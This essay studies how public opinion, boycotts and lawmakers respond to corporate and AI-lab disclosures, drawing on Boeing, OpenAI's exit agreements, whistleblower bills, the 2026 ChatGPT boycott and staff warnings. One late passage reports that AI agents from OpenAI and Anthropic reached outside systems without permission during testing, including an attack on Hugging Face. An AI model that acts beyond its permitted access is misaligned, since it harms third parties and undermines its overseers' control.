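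Newsweek's *Americans Will Pay More To Avoid Boeing* (2024) describes a March 2024 survey in which 37% of recent flyers said they would choose not to fly on Boeing planes and 39% weren't sure. A gambling website commissioned the survey, which is a reason for caution.

Alaska Airlines' results suggest that any real avoidance was brief. On its April earnings call, Alaska Air Group (2024) said that some customers had avoided booking with the airline until early February. Demand then recovered, and the company's revenue reached $2.2 billion, a record for a first quarter. The accident still cost it $162 million, mainly because it had to cancel flights while a third of its fleet was grounded. Business and first-class flyers had lost more trust in Boeing than other groups, but Alaska's revenue from corporate travel was 30% higher in February than a year earlier.

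### Accidents mattered more than testimony

Most of the measured fall in trust came before the 2024 testimony. Morning Consult's *Trust in Boeing Continues to Dip, but It's Not Impacting Airlines* (2024) reports that net trust in Boeing, the share of adults who trust the company minus the share who distrust it, fell from 25 points in December 2023 to 9 in February. Morning Consult published those figures on March 5, a few days before John Barnett's death and six weeks before Salehpour testified in the Senate, so the drop reflects the door-panel accident and the investigations that followed. The two crashes had damaged trust even more in 2018 and 2019, according to Morning Consult's *Boeing 737 Max 9 Blowout Blemishes Consumer Trust in the Air Giant* (2024).

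The most visible consequences for Boeing followed the same order. The FAA limited 737 production within weeks of the accident, and in March 2024 Boeing's chief executive announced he would leave. Kayak's surge also came in the days after the accident, although Kayak published no comparable figure for the days after the testimony.

Airlines' orders provide another test of whether Salehpour's testimony scared off buyers, because he had warned about different planes from the one in the accidents. The 787 was among them, and Qatar Airways still ordered 130 in May 2025. Airlines can ask their own engineers and regulators about such claims, and they may have concluded that he was wrong or that Boeing had fixed the problem.

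The testimony had a clearer effect in Congress. In *Blumenthal Opening Statement*, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2024) said that his subcommittee had started its investigation after Salehpour came forward, and that by June it had heard from more than a dozen whistleblowers. But The Points Guy noted that the door-panel failure had drawn more attention to the April hearings, and far fewer people might have heard of Salehpour without it. The whistleblowers' accounts may also have kept the missing bolts from looking like one team's mistake.

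### When someone else chooses the product

Boeing sells its planes to airlines and leasing companies, not to passengers. CGTN's *Boeing net orders slump to lowest in decades* (2020) reports that net orders fell during the grounding, from 893 in 2018 to 54 in 2019. After an accounting adjustment for doubtful orders, the 2019 total was minus 87, but the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2020) attributes much of that to the bankruptcy of one customer, India's Jet Airways.

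Buyers came back to Boeing. In 2025 it won more net orders than Airbus for the first time in seven years, with 1,075 against 889, according to AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026). Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026) reports that Boeing booked 165 orders in October 2026, its best October since 1997. A single leasing company placed 140 of those orders, all for the 737 MAX.

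Airlines have few alternatives to Boeing. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets, new orders can take years to arrive, and changing manufacturers means retraining pilots and mechanics. Three months after the panel blew out of one of Alaska Airlines' planes, its chief executive said "Alaska needs Boeing" (FlightGlobal, 2024). United did lease 35 Airbus jets around that time, but it did so because Boeing was late getting a new model approved.

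Passengers have even less control. They choose a route, a time and a fare, while the airline picks the plane and can change it later. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) and other groups asked airlines to let worried customers switch flights. Zhang found that Southwest, the largest MAX operator, didn't show in advance which of its flights would use the plane. Russell and Unnikrishnan (2021) reported in *The 737 Max Is Back* that most passengers didn't know they were on a MAX. Strong bookings are therefore poor evidence that people trusted Boeing again.

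Many people who use AI are in a similar position. An employer may choose the model its staff use, and customers of a bank or an app may never learn which lab's model answers their questions. If usage stays flat after a disclosure about an AI lab, some users may distrust the lab but have no practical way to leave.

Large buyers have more leverage. After the accident, Alaska Airlines sent more of its own staff to check work on Boeing's 737 production line, and Boeing paid it $162 million in compensation. A company that spends millions on an AI model could demand similar access or compensation from the lab, but an individual subscriber couldn't. A disclosure might therefore influence a lab more by worrying a few corporate customers than by angering many ordinary users.

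### Distrust can spread or help a rival

Volkswagen's scandal hurt other German carmakers, but Boeing's troubles didn't obviously hurt Airbus. American consumers' trust in Airbus has risen unevenly since mid-2019, according to Morning Consult. Trust in airlines also rose slightly in the year to February 2024, even though they flew Boeing planes.

One plausible reason is what people thought the companies had in common. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had benefited from the same reputation for German engineering that Volkswagen damaged. Airbus is Boeing's European competitor, so people could easily see it as the safer alternative. Two cases can't prove this, but if it also applies to AI, a leak showing that one lab broke its own promises would probably help its competitors, as when some users moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026. A leak about risks that every lab is taking would be more likely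 to lower trust in all of them.

Some people who rejected Volkswagen probably bought a BMW instead, while others probably avoided German cars entirely. To tell these reactions apart after a disclosure about an AI lab, researchers would need usage figures for its rivals as well as for the lab itself.

The difference also affects whether people put pressure on governments. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when dissatisfied customers can easily leave, the ones who care most tend to go first, which can leave fewer people to complain. A user who switches from one chatbot to another may feel that the problem is solved, even if both labs take the same risks. Someone who distrusts every lab can't get that reassurance by switching, and may give up or start asking for regulation.

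## The first disclosures by AI lab employees, 2024 to early 2026

The first major leak from a frontier AI lab was about OpenAI's employment contracts. It forced the company to change course within days, though there is little sign that the wider public got involved.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, announced his resignation in April 2024. On May 11 he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He expected the refusal to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He also admitted he was "a bit scared of media attention," according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from the advocacy group AI Whistleblower Initiative.

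Six days later, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that even acknowledging the agreement broke its terms, so her report was clearly a disclosure.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. But within days, Vox obtained documents that, according to Gizmodo, showed Altman and other executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

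By then OpenAI was already backing down. Piper later said the company had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her first article. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement, and said it would release former employees from the clause unless the obligation was mutual. It's unclear how many people it released. More than 500 may have signed the agreement, but AIWI found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. The forum post *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so.

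### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to regulators

The "Right to Warn" letter, signed by 13 people, came out on June 4, less than three weeks after the Vox report. Apart from its complaints about confidentiality, the letter was a warning from insiders. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations." In an accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo made one specific claim, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. A March 2025 Wall Street Journal account seems to describe the same episode. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the Journal reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without a safety committee's approval.

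Platformer also noted that the signatories may have given little detail because their agreements with the company prevented them from saying more. Kokotajlo was free of the exit agreement but still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he was hired. An insider who obeys such terms can warn the public but can't easily provide the evidence that would make the warning persuasive.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied trying to block such reports. The SEC hasn't said publicly whether it acted, but members of Congress responded more visibly. Five senators wrote to Altman in July, and Grassley followed in August with questions about the agreements. Warren and Trahan, Democratic lawmakers from Massachusetts,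 wrote separately, citing both the exit agreements and the open letter.

### From court filings to the February 2026 resignations

The exit agreements came up again in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about his role in the agreements. Markov was describing events he had witnessed, so his statement was partly a disclosure. By then he worked for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

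Most of the other revelations in 2025 came from anonymous employees talking to reporters. Two prominent resignations followed in February 2026, when safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. Both resignations were insider warnings, since OpenAI had already announced the advertising and Sharma's letter contained few specifics.

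In the same week, insiders revealed that OpenAI had disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission. Even with a well-timed poll, it would have been hard to separate people's reactions to the three stories.

### Little sign of a public response

No pollster appears to have asked Americans how closely they followed any of these events, and nobody seems to have published an analysis of search interest in them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but that figure doesn't show how many had heard of Kokotajlo or Sharma. The exit agreements also competed for attention with other news about OpenAI. Fortune (2024) listed them among several embarrassments for the company that month, including the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice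 sounded like hers.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,089 voters on May 18, 2024, the day after the Vox report. It surveyed voters again from June 1 to 5, for *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. The results it announced covered AI misuse and regulation, but not the exit agreements or the letter. AIPI had asked directly about events at OpenAI after the company's board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. In *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations*, most respondents said those events increased the need for regulation, though a single poll can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

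Measures repeated over time are more useful. Pew Research Center regularly asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the poll's results. OpenAI occasionally announces how many people use ChatGPT each week.

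| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52%, August 2023 | 51%, August 2024 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide (OpenAI) | 100 million, November 2023 | 200 million, August 2024 |

The Pew figures suggest that the 2024 revelations had no lasting effect on general concern about AI. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain this, because nearly half of respondents were not in the "more concerned" group in 2023. However, concern could have risen and fallen again between the two polls, and people could have lost trust in OpenAI without becoming more worried about AI.

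Two Quinnipiac polls taken 11 months apart found a substantial rise in pessimism about AI's effect on daily life. The February 2026 resignations fell between them, but we can't tell from two polls whether the rise came before or after the resignations. Growing majorities also feared that AI would take jobs and damage education, and these fears seem more likely than a researcher's resignation to explain the rise.

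ChatGPT's user numbers doubled over a period that included both the exit-agreement scandal and the letter. OpenAI had made a more capable model, GPT-4o, available to free users four days before the Vox report, so new users could have offset some who left in protest. Users had little reason to leave, since the contracts harmed employees and not users. The figures for early 2026 are also hard to interpret, because a boycott of ChatGPT over a different issue began within weeks of the resignations.

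No sizable street protest seems to have followed these revelations either. About 60 people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, but they were protesting the company's handling of its public safety commitments, which outsiders could check without a whistleblower.

### What companies and lawmakers did

The exit-agreement story also affected OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which said in July 2024 that it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements and wouldn't enforce the old ones. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy for employees who raise concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that the policy lacked detail and sent complaints through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

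These changes were voluntary, and any lab could still write a restrictive contract. Ordinary US whistleblower protections also left a gap because they focus on illegal activity, as the signatories of the 2024 letter complained and Bullock and Arnold (2025) note.

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it extends the state's existing protections to people who report catastrophic risks as well as legal violations. It also requires internal reporting channels. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that the law covers too little. It applies only to the largest developers, and it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

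Before passing the bill, legislators also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reported that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection.

It's hard to say how much the disclosures contributed to SB 53. Booth's *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (2025) describes the law's protections as a response to concerns raised by employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The expert report that informed the law also cited the "Right to Warn" letter. But State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced its broader predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before OpenAI's exit agreements became public. The disclosures probably helped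 whistleblower protection survive after Newsom vetoed that bill, though the idea also faced unusually little opposition. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* observes that even some industry figures who generally opposed AI regulation accepted it.

Congress has moved more slowly. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as cosponsors (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate sent it to a committee that day, and as of June 2026 the bill tracker Legisletter listed no further action (*S. 1792*). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

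The bill would let employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but object to one phrase. The bill protects people who report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however weak.

They also recommend protecting people who go public after other channels fail. As written, the bill covers employees who report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress, but it probably wouldn't protect those who publish an open letter like the one in 2024.

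### Which cases changed something

The most detailed collection of AI whistleblower cases is the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Case Studies*, which covers six cases involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources, chosen from more than 70. The group wants to encourage and support insiders who speak up, and it didn't ask the companies for their side. It reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company, but it counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, which makes the standard easy to meet.

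| Case | What followed, according to AIWI | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | OpenAI dropped the terms | The company, after press coverage |
| Violent and sexual images from Microsoft's image generator (2024) | Microsoft updated safety features | The company, after an employee wrote to regulators and senators |
| Meta rules allowing chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children (2025) | Meta revised the rules; 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies; the Senate opened an investigation | The company and officials |
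| OpenAI cutting safety tests from months to days (2025) | Scrutiny from Congress | Lawmakers |
| OpenAI holding back research on AI's economic harms (2025) | Wide press coverage | Nobody identified |
| OpenAI disbanding its Mission Alignment team (2026) | Damaging press coverage | Nobody identified |

AIWI records no public protest or boycott resulting from any of the 16 anonymous cases. For about seven, it lists little beyond criticism, press coverage or a worse reputation. People did organize in two of the older named cases, both at Google. After the company pushed out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, about 7,000 people signed an open letter. Employees also organized after Jack Poulson resigned in 2018 over a censored search engine for China, which Google later abandoned. In both cases much of the pressure came from Google's own staff, whom the company needed to keep.

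Officials acted most forcefully when children were at risk, as in the cases of Meta's chatbot rules and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. More than 30 current and former xAI workers told reporters about users asking its Grok chatbot for child sexual abuse material. Prosecutors and attorneys general could apply existing laws to identifiable harm, but no comparable law specified how long OpenAI had to test a model.

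AIWI sometimes implies more influence than the timing supports. It notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after a Washington Post story based on former employees' accounts. But French prosecutors had been investigating X, the social network Musk owns along with xAI, since January 2025, so the story can't have started the case.

The group's claims about legislation have the same weakness. It says two of the six named cases significantly influenced the introduction of new laws. One is Frances Haugen's, which it credits for the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. But the EU proposed its act in December 2020 and Britain published a draft of its own in May 2021, both before Haugen's leak, so she didn't prompt them, though she may have strengthened them. The other is Kokotajlo's, which the group links to SB 53, but AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders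 Speak Up?* says the direct link between his case and policy "is unknown."

The collection also omits leaks outside its focus on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, lists one about xAI asking more than 200 employees to record their faces to train Grok. Counting more of these leaks would probably lower the share of leaks that changed anything.

### Support for protecting whistleblowers

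Few polls have specifically covered AI whistleblowers. The clearest is the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, an online survey of 1,000 California voters on August 4–5, 2024. In it, 69% of voters preferred broad whistleblower protections, covering contractors and any safety concern, while 17% preferred narrow ones, covering only direct employees and violations of a company's safety policy.

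That lead may overstate public support, because AIPI was campaigning for the bill and "any concerns about safety" is hard to reject when a pollster mentions no drawbacks, such as leaked trade secrets. Still, the result gives a rough test of whether public opinion shaped the law. When California passed SB 53 a year later, the law excluded contractors, as did the option that only 17% had chosen.

Supporters of the federal bill cite a different poll. Smulison's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 81% of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritize stronger protections for employees who report corporate fraud, and that 44% would be more inclined to support a candidate who backed stronger whistleblower protections. The poll asked about whistleblowers in general, not AI. Whistleblower Network News, which covers and supports whistleblowers, commissioned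 the poll, and its archive dates it to October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

Supporting a policy in a poll also doesn't make someone likely to choose a candidate based on it. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in importance to Americans, even though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Whistleblower protection is a small part of AI policy, so lawmakers could let Grassley's bill sit in committee without much fear of losing votes.

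## The ChatGPT boycott of February and March 2026

Supporters of the ChatGPT boycott in early 2026 objected to OpenAI executives' political donations and to a contract that OpenAI itself had announced with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Although no leak caused the boycott, it helps predict how people would respond to a disclosure because it shows what users do when they object to an AI company and can get a close substitute for free.

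### From political donations to a Pentagon contract

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, began before the contract. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. A loose coalition of activists started the campaign in response, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organizers said one of the campaign's first Instagram posts got 20 million views in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely.

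Meanwhile, the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on the military's classified networks, refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on February 26 that officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its safeguards (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). The next day Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced a deal to effectively replace it in classified work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*.

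OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, but many people didn't believe the contract would enforce them. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that a Reddit post urging people to "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" got 30,000 upvotes and that QuitGPT's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers. Some people also cited Brockman's donation. The United States attacked Iran that same Saturday, February 28, which may have made a military contract look worse.

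QuitGPT therefore had an audience and a simple request ready when the news broke. That matters because, as Klandermans argues, willing people rarely act until somebody asks them. Most whistleblowers can't count on a campaign already running.

### What the app data recorded

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Each figure below is the change from the previous day in the United States.

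| Measure | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | — | +295% | — |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | — | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | — |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads rose by a much larger percentage than ChatGPT's fell. With each app's Thursday downloads set at 100, Claude had 137 on Friday and about 207 on Saturday, while ChatGPT had 114 on Friday, 99 on Saturday and 94 on Sunday. Most of ChatGPT's weekend decline reversed Friday's increase.

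The drop in ChatGPT's daily users also looks smaller over a longer period. Many people presumably use ChatGPT for work or school, so some decline on a Saturday is normal. Lee puts US daily users only 2% below the previous week. Visits to the website were down 17%, but that figure appears to compare a Sunday with the Monday before it.

Claude reached first place among free iPhone apps in the US on Saturday. Appfigures, another tracking company, estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 88% that day and passed ChatGPT's for the first time, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Lee says Claude first passed ChatGPT on Monday, March 2. Appfigures also found Claude in first place in six other countries, including Canada and Germany.

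But Claude had already been climbing for weeks. It ranked 124th on January 28 and had moved up roughly 100 places by February 22, before Amodei's statement. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits Super Bowl advertising with raising Claude's daily users by 11%. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, also warned that politics might not explain the whole surge. The dispute still seems to have made a large difference, because the last 20 or so places probably required far more downloads than the first 100.

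### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

If 100 people uninstalled ChatGPT on Friday, a 295% rise means that 395 did so on Saturday. The percentage doesn't show what share of users left, because that also depends on how many people had the app.

| Invented number of people with the app | Share uninstalling on Friday | Share uninstalling on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.95% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.395% |
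| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0395% |

All three rows show the same 295% rise. In the first row, losing users at Saturday's pace for a month would put the app in serious trouble. In the last, few people at the company would notice the change without checking the uninstall figures.

A one-day change can also mislead if the day before was unusual. In Lee's longer comparison, uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaged 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the usual level. If 100 a day was normal, there were 800 extra uninstalls over the four days.

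Even an exact count of uninstalls wouldn't measure how many people had quit ChatGPT. Someone can delete the app and keep using ChatGPT in a browser, or reinstall the app a week later. Uninstall data also excludes people who cancel a $20 subscription but keep the free app, although losing a subscriber costs OpenAI more than losing a free user.

### The campaign's own totals

QuitGPT's totals grew quickly, but they counted more than cancellations. Early in the campaign, organizers said more than 17,000 people had signed pledges saying they had cancelled their subscriptions or would do so. By early March, the campaign claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure that combined cancellations, shared messages and sign-ups, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026). FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives a later total of 2.5 million,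 which also included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. Someone who signed a pledge, shared a post and cancelled might have been counted more than once.

Many of the 1.5 million people the campaign claimed by early March apparently joined before the Pentagon deal. The forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* gives a total of 700,000, and a commenter updated it to 1.2 million while discussing the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which came before the deal. If most of them had joined by then, the deal can't explain why they did.

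The organizers later told Psst.org in an interview that 4.5 million people had joined, but estimated that they had directly caused only about 200,000 cancellations, fewer than one for every 20 members. Psst.org hadn't verified either number, and its introduction to the interview still credits the campaign with mobilizing over four million people to cancel. The organizers also said uninstalls had risen by almost 600%, about twice the largest jump Lee reports.

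Even 200,000 cancellations would make QuitGPT a substantial boycott, and some supporters also rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that supporters' grievances went well beyond the contract to include dislike of Trump, data privacy, protection for artists and the water that data centers use. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year, according to the organizers. Losing that contract would cost OpenAI as much as losing several thousand individual subscribers.

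### Why leaving was easy

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the boycott, argued in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that effective boycotts are narrow and easy. Cancelling ChatGPT took ten seconds, he wrote, and the alternatives were as good or better. Facebook users had felt trapped because their friends and family were there, but a chatbot works just as well if none of your friends use it. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing the details that other chatbots had saved about a user.

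The boycott is a poor guide to how the public would react to a disclosure about risks that every lab takes, because switching was easy. QuitGPT's supporters could move to a company that had just refused the terms they objected to, but people who distrusted the whole industry would have to give up AI altogether. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* says that for many people, deleting ChatGPT may feel "about as realistic as deleting Google Search."

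### ChatGPT kept growing but lost market share

The increase in uninstalls lasted more than two weeks. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) places the peak in the week of March 9–15, again at about three times the usual level. Claude led in daily downloads only from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by much less than before the dispute.

ChatGPT kept growing worldwide despite the boycott. Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that the app reached one billion monthly users in May, faster than any app before it. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* says OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once or twice. Global totals could also hide a loss of American users, who were most of the people following the dispute.

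ChatGPT's market share, however, fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, dropping below half for the first time in March, during the boycott. Sensor Tower calculates market share from the number of people who use each assistant on the web or in an app. Nolan (2026) gives the shares of ChatGPT's main rivals, and *ChatGpt's market share falls below 50%, competitors advance* (John, 2026) gives the user numbers.

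| Assistant | Users a few months earlier | Users at latest count | Share, end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | — | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 326 million | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 60 million | 245 million | 10.3% |

A company can lose market share without losing users if its competitors grow faster. These figures imply a total of about 2.37 billion users, counting people once for each assistant they use. If Gemini hadn't gained its 336 million users and nothing else had changed, ChatGPT's share would have been about 54%. Without Claude's extra 185 million users, it would have been just over 50% instead of just under. Gemini's growth therefore reduced ChatGPT's share more than Claude's did.

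Google had advantages unrelated to the Pentagon. It built Gemini into Android phones and its other products, and Gemini was gaining before the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported on February 5 that visits to Gemini's website had risen 28% in December 2025, while visits to ChatGPT's had fallen by almost 6%. Some boycotters may have chosen Gemini too, but its US downloads rose only 9% while Claude's were rising sharply.

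The boycott probably contributed more to Claude's growth, particularly in the United States, where Claude's share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. Huang says that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. But Claude was also keeping more of the users it attracted, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. An interrupted time series could help estimate the boycott's lasting effect, but it would need monthly US figures from well before February.

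### OpenAI changes the contract

OpenAI announced new contract terms on March 2, three days after the deal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes both versions. The original terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The amended terms prohibited the military from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use its services.

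Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the change followed a widespread backlash, and that Sam Altman approached a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to rework the contract. The two sides hadn't yet signed the new language when Axios published its story. Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

This is good evidence that public criticism affected the company, but it doesn't show how much the lost users mattered. When OpenAI announced the change, it had seen only a few days of higher uninstalls. The change also closed a gap that Amodei had described on February 26, when he warned that the government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Users' anger may have made OpenAI act faster, but the company learned what to fix from its critics' legal arguments. Altman also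 had to answer to his staff, and planned an all-staff meeting for the next day.

The Pentagon probably gave up little with this concession, since one official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still allow the military to collect Americans' data incidentally, as PRISM did. The published amendment left the terms on autonomous weapons unchanged.

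The change to the Pentagon contract didn't end the boycott either. Uninstalls peaked a week or more after the announcement, and QuitGPT was still campaigning in June. Its organizers were also demanding that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, a demand the contract change couldn't meet.

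## The autumn 2026 warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff and how opinion moved

In September 2026, six months after the ChatGPT boycott helped Anthropic win users, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI resigned and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." His posts spread unusually widely. Pollsters had been asking Americans the same questions about AI for months or years, so we can compare answers to a few of them from before and after his warning.

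### What came out, and who revealed it

During testing over the summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents reached outside computer systems without permission. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that the companies announced this about a week apart. But Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, writes that OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had reported the breach. Outside investigators later found an incident involving a German-language wiki that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Reuters reported it on September 4. The New York Times reported others on September 23 and 25, involving an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

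Koch works with AI whistleblowers and was arguing against self-regulation, so he had reason to stress OpenAI's silence. Still, these were that autumn's clearest examples of hidden facts, and outsiders exposed them, as they had exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X on September 8 that he was leaving. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first."

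The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. If that figure comes from X's own counter, it includes repeat views, people outside the United States and people who scrolled past without reading. Probably far fewer Americans read the posts.

Two Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Both still worked at Anthropic, which made them much harder to dismiss as disgruntled than someone who had just quit.

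These statements were warnings and revealed almost no hidden facts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that the concerns "are not necessarily new." In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent had already put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan probably surprised many readers, but it didn't reveal a concealed event or document.

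Company leaders were also saying similar things. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Within days of the resignation, Dario Amodei called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. By mid-September the public was hearing much the same message from Coxon and the executives he was criticizing, so it is very hard to isolate his influence.

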